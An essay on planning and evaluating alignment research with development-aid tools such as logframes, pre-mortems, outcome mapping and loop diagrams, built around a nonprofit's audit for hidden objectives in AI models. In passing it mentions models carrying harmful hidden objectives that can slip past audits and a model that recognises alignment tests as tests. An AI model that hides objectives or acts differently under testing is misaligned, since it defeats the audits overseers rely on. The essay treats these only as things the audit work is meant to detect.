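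| 2 | The audit took two days, so the developer skipped slower tests and released the model three weeks early | The chain counts adoption as progress, whatever it displaces | Agree in advance which tests the audit does not replace |

The team could have drawn some of these on a more detailed map, and an arrow for false confidence belongs there anyway. But an arrow doesn't show which check a developer would drop, or when. The remark about the funder would never appear on a diagram, because its writer would have had to contradict the director to put it there.

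False reassurance could outweigh the audit's benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 models have harmful hidden objectives, that monitoring after release would catch 50 of them in time, and that the audit catches 40 before release. If the developer uses both, and monitoring works equally well on the models the audit misses, 30 aren't caught in time. If a clean audit persuades the developer to drop the monitoring, 60 aren't caught, ten more than with no audit. The nonprofit couldn't tell the difference from its own results, since the audit catches 40 in both cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, among the organizational conditions that affect whether people detect and contain a technical failure.

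### Manifund's failure question

Some funders ask applicants for a short pre-mortem. Manifund is a website where projects publish their applications so that donors can decide which to support. Its form includes the question "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?"

Organizations' answers can differ a lot. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, wanted to hire more researchers and turn its ideas into policy. The Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted to expand a grant programme covering brain technology, computer security, and interactions among many AI systems.

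| Applicant | Cause of failure | Could somebody check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research mistakes, or the wrong priorities | Hardly: any research group could give this answer |
| Forethought | Good ideas that nobody acts on | Yes, by following up particular recommendations |
| Forethought | Failure to attract and keep the best people | Partly, against its plan to hire at least three researchers |
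| Forethought | Being too slow if AGI arrives extremely soon | Yes, if it gives a date |
| Foresight Institute | Most funded projects are weaker than expected, or hit obstacles and miss their milestones | Yes, from the milestones |
| Foresight Institute | The three areas turn out not to matter for AI safety | Not for years, unless it names an earlier sign |

Neither applicant names lack of money as a cause of failure. That would have been a poor answer, since the donor reading it is deciding whether to provide the money. Forethought comes closest to blaming general difficulty in its first answer. It says that it seeks outside feedback and tries to keep a strong internal culture of criticism, but that avoiding such mistakes is hard. Its second answer is more useful because it identifies a specific link, from research to adoption, and Forethought has staff whose job is to get the research adopted.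 The Foresight Institute's two causes correspond closely to implementation failure and theory failure. Anyone reviewing the programme later, as Manifund has done with some of its past grants, could at least tell which had occurred.

Both applicants write much more about causes than about outcomes. The worst outcome either mentions is having little or no effect. Yet Forethought publishes research on how people might use AI to stage a coup, which could conceivably help somebody plan one. The Foresight Institute wants to explore whether researchers can both speed up brain emulation and make it safe enough, and a grant might help speed it up without making it safe enough. Either applicant may have considered these risks carefully, but grant applicants have good reason to describe failures that would only waste the donor's money.

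Gandhi and colleagues found that people tend to choose flattering causes even without a donor to impress. By that standard Forethought is fairly candid, since three of its four causes are largely its own responsibility. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran pre-mortems on government strategies in a trusted group with no written record, partly because a leak could weaken support for the strategy. The nonprofit should likewise hold its session in private and write its public Manifund answer afterwards. A good answer might be that no developer grants access by June 2027, leaving an audit that works only on open models. Another might be that a developer treats a clean result as a reason to stop monitoring, leaving users less safe. Funders could encourage answers like the second by asking separately how a project might do harm if it succeeded.

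### From a list to priorities

A pre-mortem produces an unordered list of risks, most of which will be minor. At Savannah River, staff later graded 40 per cent of the risks from pre-mortems as low, only 13 per cent as high, and another 6 per cent as disasters outside anyone's control.

It helps to merge duplicates first. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rule for grouping AI incidents that also works for plans. Two incidents belong together if the same concrete measure would prevent or detect both, and "be more careful" doesn't count as a measure. By this rule, the two reasons from the nonprofit's second round are separate problems, even though in both the developer relies too much on the audit. A clear statement of what the audit misses might keep the monitoring in place without stopping a company that is in a hurry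 to release.

EFCOG ranks risks by giving each person three stickers to put on the ones that worry them most. This takes a few minutes, but worry mixes up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, and people may vote for whatever they have just heard described most vividly. The nonprofit can instead apply the two tests it used for assumptions to each reason and add those that pass both to the same table, as the departure of two key researchers easily would.

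The new reasons may also change the team's probability estimates, but the team should write down its estimates before the session and wait a few days afterward to revise them. Otherwise people may lower an estimate only because they have just spent an afternoon explaining how the plan failed.

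## What development agencies learned from requiring these maps

Aid donors have for decades asked applicants for complete logframes, rather than the one short question about failure that Manifund asks, and their experience shows a good deal about what happens when a planning exercise becomes a condition of funding. USAID's enthusiasm for the logframe faded in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but by then other agencies had taken it up. Britain's aid ministry, the Overseas Development Administration (ODA), adopted it in 1986. Germany's technical cooperation agency, GTZ, built it into a longer procedure with workshops, called ZOPP, which Norway, Denmark and the European Community copied. The World Bank and Sweden's agency, Sida, did not adopt the logframe until the 1990s. By the time Gasper (2000) reviewed this history in *Logical Frameworks*, nearly all aid agencies used it and most made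 it compulsory.

Gasper worked from agencies' internal reviews, published surveys and his own interviews. He noted that the surveys mostly recorded the opinions of senior administrators, project managers and consultants. Recipients had harsher views but rarely got the chance to give them.

### Gasper's three failures

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"* (1999), Gasper named three recurring failures: the logic-less frame, the lack-frame and the lock-frame.

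A logic-less frame is a table made up after the real decisions to make an existing project appear logically designed. ODA had many of them, and one of its officials wrote in 1994 that the ministry had introduced the logframe by edict and that staff didn't use it to plan, but usually filled in the boxes at the last minute to secure funding. Many of the tables made no sense, and ODA had to launch a large effort to improve them. A logframe is useful mainly because it can reveal a missing step while there is still time to change the project, and a table written afterwards can't do that.

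A lack-frame leaves out something vital because the project doesn't fit in the table's boxes. USAID staff spoke of "jamming" too many steps into four levels. The agency funded a project to improve manpower planning in Jamaica, and the indicator for its goal was a fall in national unemployment. Many things affect a country's unemployment rate more than a planning project does, and the table had no room for the steps between the two. Gasper suggests that evaluators should instead have followed the people the project dealt with and compared their employment with that of similar people.

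Agencies also tended to allow each project only one purpose. Many projects aim both to deliver a service quickly and to build an institution that can keep delivering it. If planners drop the activities that serve the slower aim, the project is worse even though its table is neater.

A lock-frame stays fixed while conditions change. The European Union's PHARE programme, the world's largest aid programme in the 1990s, used logframes in Central and Eastern Europe after the end of communism, when conditions were changing unusually fast. Richard Hummelbrunner, who worked on PHARE projects as a consultant and manager, describes the problems in FASID's *Beyond Logframe* (2010). Projects were short, but approval for a change could take up to a year. Because of the tendering rules, one firm usually planned a project and another carried it out, so the people doing the work had no part in the reasoning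 behind it. Officials and experts judged one another by how closely they kept to the plan. Hummelbrunner thinks this produced satisfactory reports but did little to improve the projects.

His account relies on his own experience, but GTZ's staff reported much the same about ZOPP. They feared that a change would look like an admission of error, they felt bound to their partners, and they didn't want the work of applying for new approvals. The nonprofit with the audit could easily end up in this position. It plans to stop polishing the audit and finish a basic version early if AI progress speeds up, and it should get its funder to agree to that before the grant starts.

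### Why agencies kept a tool their staff disliked

Sida had long asked its partners for a hierarchy of objectives but not numerical targets, because it preferred exploratory programmes that built up institutions. In the 1990s it began to demand the full logframe, although its staff had not yet mastered the method and the agency did not use it for its own operations. According to a 1996 follow-up in Zambia and Zimbabwe, the demand seriously disrupted cooperation in some cases. One person there asked whether it was right to demand of others what one cannot do oneself.

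Sida later commissioned a review of how development charities were using logframes. *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005) draws on questionnaires from 18 organizations, including donors, consultancies, and charities in Europe and developing countries, and on telephone interviews with some staff, who were promised anonymity. The sample is small and largely self-selected, and only one or two people spoke for each organization. All the interviews were with headquarters staff. Since the answers suggested that managers like logframes more than field workers do, the review may well understate how unpopular logframes were.

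Most of the organizations used the logframe to plan a project and then put it aside. Some staff tried to protect the people in the field from it by writing the tables and reports in the office, in whatever form the donor wanted. One charity sent its partners a spreadsheet with a complex set of indicators to choose from. Some partners guessed correctly that the charity could never handle all the information, so they hired consultants to fill it in.

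Bakewell and Garbutt also found a lock-frame in Central America, where a charity's partner had promised in its logframe to construct a building so that a social enterprise could expand. The enterprise turned out to be losing money, but the partner still felt obliged to build and eventually begged the charity for permission to postpone. Consulting more people didn't help and could make the problem worse. One charity spent two years preparing the logframe for a water project, and others reported that nobody wanted to reopen a logframe after so many hours of negotiation.

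The logframe survived partly because donors insisted on it. But charities' own managers also found it useful, because a shared format made it much easier to compare the dozens of projects they oversaw. Some managers resented having to write logframes for their donors while requiring them from their own partners. One Swedish charity admitted that it demanded logframes even though Sida's rules were fairly relaxed, because it saw no other way to manage its grants. The people who did most of the extra work could not easily refuse, since those who benefited from the logframe were in a position to require it. Everybody was also under pressure to show results, and even the organizations that had given up the logframe had no striking alternative to offer.

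Bakewell and Garbutt proposed that a funder and a charity agree only on the goal and the first step, then review the situation and choose the next step together. The charity would have to explain its changes of direction, and the funder would penalize failure to learn instead of failure to follow the original plan. Bakewell and Garbutt doubted that donors who had to justify growing aid budgets would accept this. Evaluators have since developed several methods for work that unfolds this way.

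### Work whose results are hard to count

A logframe needs an indicator for every objective, which favours objectives that are easy to count. Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, saw the same bias across the agency. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he blamed the "counter-bureaucracy", his term for the parts of the US government that deal with budgets, accountability and oversight. According to Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), a summary of his essay, their reporting rules left staff too little time to identify and design projects, and pushed them toward short-term results. Natsios coined the term "obsessive measurement disorder" for the belief that counting everything in government programmes leads to better policy and management.

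His central argument is that the programmes that transform a country are often the hardest to measure and the riskiest. An agency can report within a year how many children it has vaccinated. If it helps a health ministry manage its own clinics, it may wait a decade to find out whether the help worked, and by then many other things will have affected the ministry. Staff who have to report numbers every year will therefore tend to choose vaccination programmes, even where helping the ministry matters more.

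Natsios's account is valuable because he had seen the agency from the inside, but a former administrator could also be expected to want less oversight. He was criticizing a whole system of rules, and planning tables are only a small part of it. His remedies included a new way of measuring results, so he did not oppose measurement itself.

The choice of indicator affects what staff have reason to do. Gasper quotes a project for craft workers that counted the days of accounting courses they attended and the number of groups that received loans. Staff with those targets have a reason to supply the planned courses even if the craft workers turn out to need something else. Another project set a target that craft workers themselves should propose at least 60 per cent of the support activities. That share is just as easy to count, and the target gives staff a reason to listen to the craft workers.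 Similarly, a funder could ask the nonprofit how many of its design changes came from developers' testing staff, rather than how many models it had tested.

### The theory of change as the next form to fill in

By 2012 many people in aid hoped that theories of change would bring back the analysis that logframes were meant to encourage. ODA's successor, the Department for International Development (DFID), had been working with theories of change formally since 2010 and wanted to know how others used them. For *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, Vogel (2012) interviewed 40 people from nine donor agencies, seven international charities, and nine research and training organizations. She found them through an email survey and recommendations, and some volunteered, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

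The interviewees had no common definition of a theory of change, but they agreed on what it should cover: the context, the long-term change, the sequence leading to it, the assumptions, and a diagram with a written summary. Most of this would fit in a logframe, but they valued the discussion, in which people question assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. Many thought the logframe had been designed to prompt the same discussion and had become a superficial contractual exercise. They felt strongly that the same would happen to the theory of change if donors made it mandatory. Vogel advised donors to encourage the thinking within their existing procedures and not to prescribe a product. Irish Aid was already doing something similar by working on the strategy behind its programmes without asking for diagrams.

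Cieslik and Leeuwis report in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development* that many donors now demand an explicit and credible theory of change. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group also describes the requirement as common.

Vogel's interviewees were predicting what would happen, based mainly on what had happened to the logframe. Craig Valters, a researcher at the London School of Economics, was able to observe what did happen. Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, explains that from April 2012 Valters's research programme worked with The Asia Foundation, a development organization that gave researchers access to its country programmes. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, though it comes from a single organization that was interested enough in the method to let researchers study it.

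Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, found that staff often considered the process helpful because it gave them more freedom to explain and analyse their work. But it also produced top-down accounts that reflected donors' interests more than the lives of the people the programmes affected. The same kind of document could be used to learn, communicate or get money, depending largely on the personalities involved. A new format doesn't change the unequal relationship between donors and the organizations they pay. Valters concluded that this relationship discourages critical reflection, and that the reflection risks being illusory.

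Green had wondered whether theories of change would end up like the logframe. Valters's evidence suggests that they partly had, although staff still learned something from the process even when the finished document mainly suited the donor. In a follow-up report, *Theories of Change* (2015), Valters argued that the approach needs a radical shift toward learning, which both donors and the people they fund would have to support.

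### Is the tool to blame, or the requirement?

Logframes have advantages, and some of their sharpest critics describe them well. Gasper repeats an example from ODA of how officials used to state an objective: "to send three fisheries experts to country X to promote fishery development". The sentence does not separate the inputs, activities, outputs and purpose, so a reader cannot tell what the experts are supposed to do or why three would be enough. Writing each of these in a separate box makes missing steps hard to overlook. One donor told Bakewell and Garbutt that the logframe had reduced people's tendency to "waffle".

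A shared table also helps people in different jobs work together. In the 1990s, social planners in the British ministry used the assumptions column to raise questions that engineers and economists had been able to brush aside. On an Oxfam blog, a former ODA official recalls a three-day logframe course that aimed to give the whole team a common understanding of good design. Funders also need some way to choose between projects and check on them. *Three Approaches to Monitoring* (2010), a comparison of monitoring methods, describes logframes as suited to senior decision-makers who have to summarize and compare projects, and participatory methods as better suited to field staff.

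INTRAC's guide *The logical framework* says the debate over the logframe may be so fierce because development workers are not free to choose when to use it. A 1987 USAID working paper argued that the logframe was good but that its users were misapplying it. Defenders who take this view usually recommend more training.

Gasper reasonably replies that if the logframe works only when its users are skilled, motivated and unhurried, then any plan to introduce it assumes those conditions, and an agency should check them as it would check the assumptions behind a dam. Where those conditions don't hold and training can't create them, the agency shouldn't require the logframe. He blamed both the tool and its setting. Donors had far more power than recipients, which distorted how people used the logframe. The logframe also presupposes agreed objectives and well-understood causes, which are more common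 in engineering and the military than in aid.

Requiring logframes explains some of their failures better than others. Logic-less frames result almost entirely from compulsion, because nobody would invent a logframe after the fact for their own use. Lock-frames also result mostly from compulsion, because a team that answers only to itself can change its plan whenever it likes. But a team that uses a logframe voluntarily can leave out something vital just as easily as a grant applicant can, since the boxes have the same limited room either way.

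None of these studies compared projects that had to produce a logframe with similar projects that did not. They can show how the requirement went wrong, but not whether aid would have been better without it.

### How a tidy map misleads

Unemployment in Jamaica could have fallen for reasons unconnected with the planning project, and the project could still have claimed the credit. Gasper observes that projects tend to take credit for good national figures and blame outside factors for bad ones. Even an honest team may be unable to say what share of a result is its own, because the effect of one cause can depend on another. Suppose a developer trains ten models with hidden objectives. It would fix three with a strong safety team and no audit, two with a weak team and the audit, and nine with both the strong team and the audit. The nonprofit can say that its audit led to six more fixes, since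 the strong team alone would have fixed three. The safety team can say that its strength led to seven more, since the weak team with the audit would have fixed two. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 13 models when the developer fixed only nine.

Maps also tend to omit people outside the project or treat them as passive. In 1997 GTZ changed its format to correct this. It redefined an output as a service available to people, and the purpose as what those people do with it, which the project doesn't control. The nonprofit's table of actors has a similar effect, but it lists only the people the nonprofit needs. It omits other groups that may be offering the same developer their own tests for the same busy week before a launch.

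Most arrows on these maps point in one direction, although results often affect their causes. When projects train staff for weak institutions in poor countries, the best trainees often leave and are hard to replace, so better training may cause an institution to lose more people. The nonprofit raised the same worry in its pre-mortem, that a developer might hire the two people who understand the code. The developer would probably hire them because the audit had impressed it.

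A logframe has no natural place for harms that the project itself causes, because its objectives are all desirable results and its assumptions are conditions outside the project. Gasper points out that the format excludes even harms that everyone expects. Unplanned benefits are also hard to fit in. Bakewell and Garbutt cite an education project whose most striking success was very difficult to report because the success came in areas that the plan had not anticipated.

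Teams could correct all of these omissions, but a funder who rewards confidence gives them a reason not to. One of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents called the risks and assumptions column the most important part of the logframe, but said that people almost always analysed risks poorly and filled in the column only for completeness. A thorough analysis might alarm the donor or show that the plan's logic doesn't hold. The local charities that repeatedly won foreign money had learned to present their thinking in the required form. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group sees a similar bias in theories of change, which often leave out other explanations for a result. It recommends that evaluators write down the most important rival explanations and collect data on them.

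The nonprofit might tell a funder that its plan has a 1.5 per cent chance of working as drawn, while a rival with a similar plan writes that developers "will adopt" its audit. If the funder chooses the rival because it sounds more certain, the nonprofit will probably leave the estimate out of its next application.

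## Mapping research whose effects are not linear

A single chain of links can't show effects that loop back on their causes or that nobody foresaw, so even a team that is entirely honest with its funder can draw a misleading map. Evaluators can use several other kinds of map, and which one is worth the effort depends on what is wrong with the chain.

### Complicated and complex

Rogers (2008), in *Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions*, distinguishes complicated problems from complex ones. A complicated problem has many parts, but experts can work out how they fit together. In a complex problem, effects emerge along the way, so nobody can spell out the path to success in advance. The distinction comes from Glouberman and Zimmerman, whose examples are sending a rocket to the moon and raising a child. One successful rocket makes the next more likely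 to succeed, whereas raising one child gives parents experience but no assurance of success with the second.

Rogers recommends using these labels for aspects of a programme and not for the whole of it. Alignment research has aspects of both kinds:

| Aspect | Label | Rogers's example | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many organizations have to act | Complicated | Eleven governments and four international sponsors fight river blindness | Several developers, a regulator and outside evaluators run the same audit |
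| Two things must both succeed | Complicated | A health service teaches mothers about feeding babies and also builds their confidence | Auditors need a developer's trust, and enough independence to report bad news |
| Different routes work in different places | Complicated | Cameras reduce car theft in one car park by catching thieves, and in another by attracting more drivers | One developer uses an audit to find faults, while another runs it only because a regulator insists |
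| Effects feed back, or jump at a threshold | Complex | Some patients can build on their recovery only after it reaches a certain level | Once most developers run an audit, the rest have to explain why they don't |
| Outcomes emerge during the work | Complex | Community projects choose their aims as opportunities arise | Researchers build a tool to study one fault, and other people find a different use for it |

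A team can draw the complicated aspects, though doing so takes a lot of work. In the campaign against river blindness, scientists knew which worm caused the disease and how to interrupt its life cycle, so one logic model could serve every country. The health service needed a diagram that showed both of its aims as essential, because pushing strong messages about nutrition could undermine mothers' confidence. The nonprofit with the audit has to strike a similar balance, since it may lose its access to developers if it publicizes every suspicion, but it isn't much use as an auditor if it keeps quiet to protect that access.

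The complex aspects are harder to map because the team can't draw an outcome that nobody has thought of. Rogers suggests either drawing a series of logic models as the work develops or replacing the causal model with a few principles to guide decisions. She still considers a simple model adequate for the parts of a programme that are well understood and tightly controlled. The nonprofit's tests on its own research models nearly fit that description, so it can keep the five-link chain and use other methods where the chain is weakest.

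### Outcome mapping

Adoption is the weakest link in the nonprofit's chain, and the team can learn very little about it from a single arrow. Outcome mapping is a way to draw that arrow in detail. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder of research in developing countries, published Earl, Carden and Smutylo's manual, *Outcome Mapping*, in 2001. The manual concentrates on changes in the behaviour of the people a programme works with directly. An evaluator of a clean-water project would normally count the filters installed and measure contaminants before and after. An outcome mapper would check whether the people responsible for the water test it, change the filters and call in experts when needed, because the water won't stay clean otherwise.

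Earl and colleagues also concentrated on behaviour because local people gradually take over a successful aid programme, so the donor's influence is smallest by the time the large benefits arrive. A donor that demands proof of its own impact is therefore trying to claim credit at the stage when its role should be smallest.

The design stage has seven steps:

1. Describe the vision, meaning the large change the programme hopes to contribute to.
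2. State the programme's mission, or how it will support that vision.
3. Name the boundary partners. These are the people and organizations that the programme works with directly and hopes to influence, usually in no more than four or five groups.
4. Write an outcome challenge for each partner, describing how that partner would behave if the programme were extremely successful.
5. Break each challenge into at most 15 progress markers, graded as changes the team would "expect to see", "like to see" and "love to see".
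6. Choose strategies for each partner. Some act on the partner directly and others change the partner's surroundings.
7. Decide how the programme itself will stay effective, for example by asking outsiders for frank criticism.

Staff then keep journals on the partners' progress and on their own work, and pick a few questions for deeper evaluation.

The choice of partner matters most. Earl and colleagues give the example of a rural charity that can't influence the finance minister but can influence farmers' organizations, which lobby the ministry. The charity should list the farmers' organizations, not the minister, as partners. Similarly, the nonprofit probably can't influence the executives who approve releases, but it can work with a developer's testing team, which reports to those executives.

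The nonprofit might write this outcome challenge: "The nonprofit intends to see a testing team that runs the audit on every new model, looks for its mistakes, and makes sure that the people who approve releases understand the results." The markers could look like this:

| Level | The testing team... | What the nonprofit could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | says how much computing time a test may use | A figure in an email |
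| Expect to see | runs the audit on a public model with a planted objective | Results it can compare with its own |
| Like to see | runs the audit on an unreleased model without help | Questions about a result the nonprofit has never seen |
| Like to see | reports a false alarm or a missed objective | An error report |
| Like to see | assigns an engineer to maintain the code | A named contact |
| Like to see | agrees with the release approvers what result would cause a delay | A written threshold |
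| Love to see | recommends a delay because of a finding, with a launch date already set | An account in the developer's published safety report |
| Love to see | rewrites part of the audit to catch something the original misses | New code |
| Love to see | warns other developers about an objective that got past the audit | Confirmation from another developer |

With these markers, the nonprofit can notice trouble long before the end of 2028. A testing team that has run the audit for six months and never reported a fault is probably not looking closely at the results. If a team reaches the "love to see" markers early, Earl and colleagues would conclude that the markers were too easy.

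They also want partners to agree to the markers, on the grounds that no successful development programme tries to change its partners against their wishes. This is reasonable for a programme that serves farmers but awkward for alignment research, because a developer can have commercial reasons for not wanting a test that delays its releases. If the nonprofit negotiates all nine markers with the developer, it is most likely to lose the one about delay.

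A second difficulty is that all nine markers could be met without any user being safer. Earl and colleagues accept this, and describe the connection between a programme's results and its intended impact as "rational, not empirical". That is reasonable when others have already established the connection, as with stopping smoking and better health, but the nonprofit's last link is still uncertain.

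Brian Belcher, who studies how research affects society, draws similar boundaries for research projects in general. His diagram, discussed in Research Impact Canada's *Conceptualizing the elements of research impact*, has three spheres. The sphere of control contains researchers' activities and outputs, the sphere of influence contains what other people do with those outputs, and the sphere of interest contains the final benefits, over which researchers have little power. For the nonprofit, the code falls in the sphere of control, the testing team's behaviour in the sphere of influence, and users' safety in the sphere of interest. An alignment team inside the developer would draw the boundaries further out. It might control whether the audit runs and have some influence over the release, so it could reasonably be held responsible for more of the results.

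Belcher and his collaborators treat the outer spheres as open to study. In *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research*, Belcher, Davel and Claus (2020) consider experiments and statistical comparisons inappropriate for research that intervenes in complex systems. They propose testing the steps in the project's theory of change instead.

### Drawing the network of actors

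Outcome mappers plan for each partner separately, but a testing team's behaviour also depends on its relations with everyone else. Participatory impact pathways analysis (PIPA), which agricultural researchers developed for projects on water and food, maps those relations. In 2008 ILAC, an initiative that helps agricultural research centres learn from their work, described it as a three-day workshop for project staff and the people they depend on.

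On the first day, participants draw a problem tree that leads from the broad problems the project could address to the ones it will tackle directly. ILAC warns that such trees are "seductively simple", because they suggest that solving a few problems will set off a chain reaction that solves the rest. Participants usually point this out themselves.

On the second day, they imagine that the project has succeeded and write down what each group is now doing differently. Then they draw two network maps, one of the current relationships between these groups and one of the relationships that success would require. They build towers on the map to show how much influence each actor has, and draw faces to show who is friendly to the project.

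On the third day, they fill in a table with a row for each actor. Each row gives the change in practice they hope to see, the knowledge, attitudes and skills behind that change, and the project's strategy for bringing it about. They turn the most important changes into dated targets. Staff and partners meet again about once a year, with a smaller meeting in between, to revise the targets and the vision.

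Comparing the two network maps can reveal much missing work. Staff on one dryland-farming project realized that seven organizations would have to spread its results, but only three were doing so. They needed to build relationships with the other four before the project ended, which neither their proposal nor their flow chart had mentioned.

The nonprofit's present map might show one friendly tester at one developer. The future map, set two years after the grant, should show who will maintain the audit, which the five-link chain leaves out. The audit will need regular updates as models change, and by 2030 the nonprofit may have no money for them. Someone else, perhaps the developer or a government testing institute, has to own the code by then, and the nonprofit should start talking to them well before December 2028.

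PIPA also requires participants to look further ahead than outcome mapping does. ILAC expects them to predict how changes in behaviour will lead to social, economic and environmental benefits, which gives an evaluator more to check.

PIPA grew partly out of an evaluation of a project in northern Nigeria to control *Striga*, a parasitic weed that severely damages cereal crops. Researchers and villagers developed the control measures together over several seasons, and what worked in one village did not necessarily work in another. Rogers uses the project as an example of work that is both complicated and complex.

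Douthwaite, Schulz and colleagues (2007), in *Impact pathway evaluation of an integrated Striga hermonthica control project*, found that the number of participating farmers rose from 44 in four pilot areas to more than 500 in 16 villages and hamlets within three seasons. Farmers adopted, on average, 3.25 of the six measures in the package, and richer farmers were less likely to adopt than others. Adopters' livelihoods improved, largely because they sold soybean grown as part of the package, and women in most of these households earned money from soybean foods. A map with one arrow from less *Striga* to bigger cereal harvests would not have shown most of this.

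Douthwaite and colleagues credit the spread to training that explained how the measures worked, at least one measure that brought quick benefits, farmers' freedom to experiment, and project staff who kept adding the farmers' own modifications to the package. The nonprofit could also offer a quick benefit. Testers may search for hidden objectives for a year without finding any, and they will lose interest. If the same software also detects ordinary flattery in an afternoon, they have a reason to keep running it.

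### Starting from what changed

All of these maps direct attention to outcomes that somebody expected. In outcome harvesting, the evaluator (the "harvester") instead starts from a change that has already happened and works backward to find out who contributed to it, which *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) compares to forensic science. The change can be good or bad, and the programme need not have intended it.

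The harvester first agrees on a question with whoever will use the answer. In one of Wilson-Grau and Britt's examples, a donor wanted to know what eight years of grants had collectively done to make global governance more democratic. The harvester then reads reports and drafts short descriptions of outcomes, each stating who changed what, when and where, and how the programme contributed. Programme staff correct the drafts and add outcomes of their own. Next, the harvester checks the descriptions with independent people who know about the change. The harvester then sorts and interprets the results, and finally helps the donor or manager decide what to do about them.

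If the nonprofit commissioned a harvest in late 2028, one description might read: "In March 2028 a developer's testing team began rewriting its alignment tests using details from real customers' work. Four months earlier, the nonprofit had shown the team that a new model recognized half of those tests as tests." The five-link map doesn't include this change, which might do more good than the audit. The harvester would ask someone at the developer, preferably with no ties to the nonprofit, whether the change happened and whether the nonprofit contributed much to it. Another description might record that the developer cancelled a contract with a different outside tester because it now had the audit.

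Wilson-Grau and Britt acknowledge that harvesters can capture only the outcomes their informants know about. This limit is serious in alignment research, where confidentiality agreements may prevent a developer's staff from describing the most important changes, and nobody may yet know about a hidden objective that the audit missed. A harvest also starts from changes, so it provides little evidence about places where the same work changed nothing. To correct for that, the nonprofit should also send the harvester to the developers that turned the audit down.

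A list of the kinds of benefit research can produce helps evaluators know where to look for its effects. The best-known list is the Payback Framework, which Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney developed at Brunel University in the 1990s to assess health research. It has five categories: knowledge; benefits to later research, such as trained staff and new methods; better-informed policies and products; benefits to health and the health service; and wider economic benefits. Evaluators combine these categories with a model of the stages from choosing a topic to the final outcomes. They pay particular attention to two points where research meets the outside world: when a funder selects the project and when researchers share their findings.

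Most of this applies to the audit if "safety" replaces "health". The paper counts as knowledge, and a developer's new testing procedure counts as a better-informed product decision. The category for later research covers the expertise that Dafoe thought the product model undervalues. The nonprofit could report that two of its researchers now train other auditors, without having to claim that this has protected anybody yet.

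### A loop diagram of the audit

A causal loop diagram helps a team see how a success could undermine itself, which none of these methods makes easy. To draw one, the team lists quantities that can rise or fall and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, other things being equal, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. The team then follows each loop back to its starting point and counts the minus signs. The loop is reinforcing, meaning it amplifies the original change, if the number is even (including zero), and balancing, meaning it counteracts that change, if the number is odd.

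The nonprofit's diagram might look like this:

```
POWER OF THE AUDIT ----(+)----> EASE OF RELEASE
on the newest models                  |
   ^        ^                        (+)
   |        |                         v
   |       (+)              MONEY FOR CAPABILITY WORK
   |        |                         |
   |   AI HELP WITH                  (+)
   |   AUDIT DESIGN                   v
   |        ^               PACE OF CAPABILITY WORK
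   |        |                     |       |
   |        +--------(+)----------+       |
   |                                      |
   +-----------------(-)------------------+
```

The outer loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. A better audit lets the developer release models sooner, the income pays for faster capability work, and the next models are harder to audit. The inner loop is reinforcing, because more capable models can also help design better audits.

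There is some evidence for both loops. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 implies that better safety measures would have let it release models sooner. Chen and colleagues' AI agents succeeded at alignment research, which supports the inner loop. The arrow from money to capability work is less certain, since a developer short of chips may be unable to spend the extra money quickly.

The signs don't show which loop is stronger. Suppose an improvement of size *x* comes back multiplied by *g* each time it goes round. If *g* is between −1 and 1, the total settles at

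x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

Suppose an improvement raises the audit's detection rate by ten percentage points. If the outer loop alone operates and *g* is −0.5, about 6.7 points remain. If the inner loop adds 0.3, *g* becomes −0.2 and about 8.3 points remain. If it adds 0.6, *g* becomes 0.1 and the improvement grows to about 11.1 points. These values are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much precision, but the example shows that the nonprofit would need to know how strong the inner loop is compared with the outer one.

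In this model the balancing loop reduces the audit's benefit but does not make the audit harmful, though additional releases could. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious harm, which makes 0.40 expected harms a year. The audit cuts the chance to 7 per cent for each model, but the developer now feels able to release six. Expected harms rise to 0.42 a year, so users are slightly worse off even though each model is safer. The break-even point is about 5.7 releases a year.

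The developer's testing team could meet all nine progress markers while this was happening. Guidance from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) advises evaluators to theorize harms as well as benefits, and a loop diagram is a fairly easy way to do that. The nonprofit might respond by asking the developer to spend the time it saves on other safety tests. But it shouldn't conclude that weaker audits are better, because delayed releases also deprive users of some benefits, and if a less careful competitor fills the gap, slowing one developer may not reduce the total harm.

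### What these methods cost

Outcome mapping and PIPA both start with a three-day workshop, which for six people means 18 working days. Earl and colleagues estimate that each monitoring session then takes one person about a day and everybody else a few hours. With quarterly sessions, the nonprofit would spend roughly 40 of its 2,600 or so working days over two years, which is manageable. But a developer's testers are unlikely to give up three days before a launch, and without them the nonprofit would be guessing about its partners' behaviour and relationships. According to the manual, small projects rarely need this level of detail, and teams can use parts of the method separately. A team of six may be able to justify no more than a table of progress markers and an hour with one tester.

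Besides taking time, the method produces results that are difficult for funders to compare. Earl and colleagues state that it isn't suitable for comparing the cost-effectiveness of different approaches. If one grantee has reached six of its nine markers and another four of twelve, the first may have chosen easier markers. A funder could require a few standard markers, such as whether a developer has run the method on an unreleased model, but this would bring back some of the rigidity that people disliked in the logframe.

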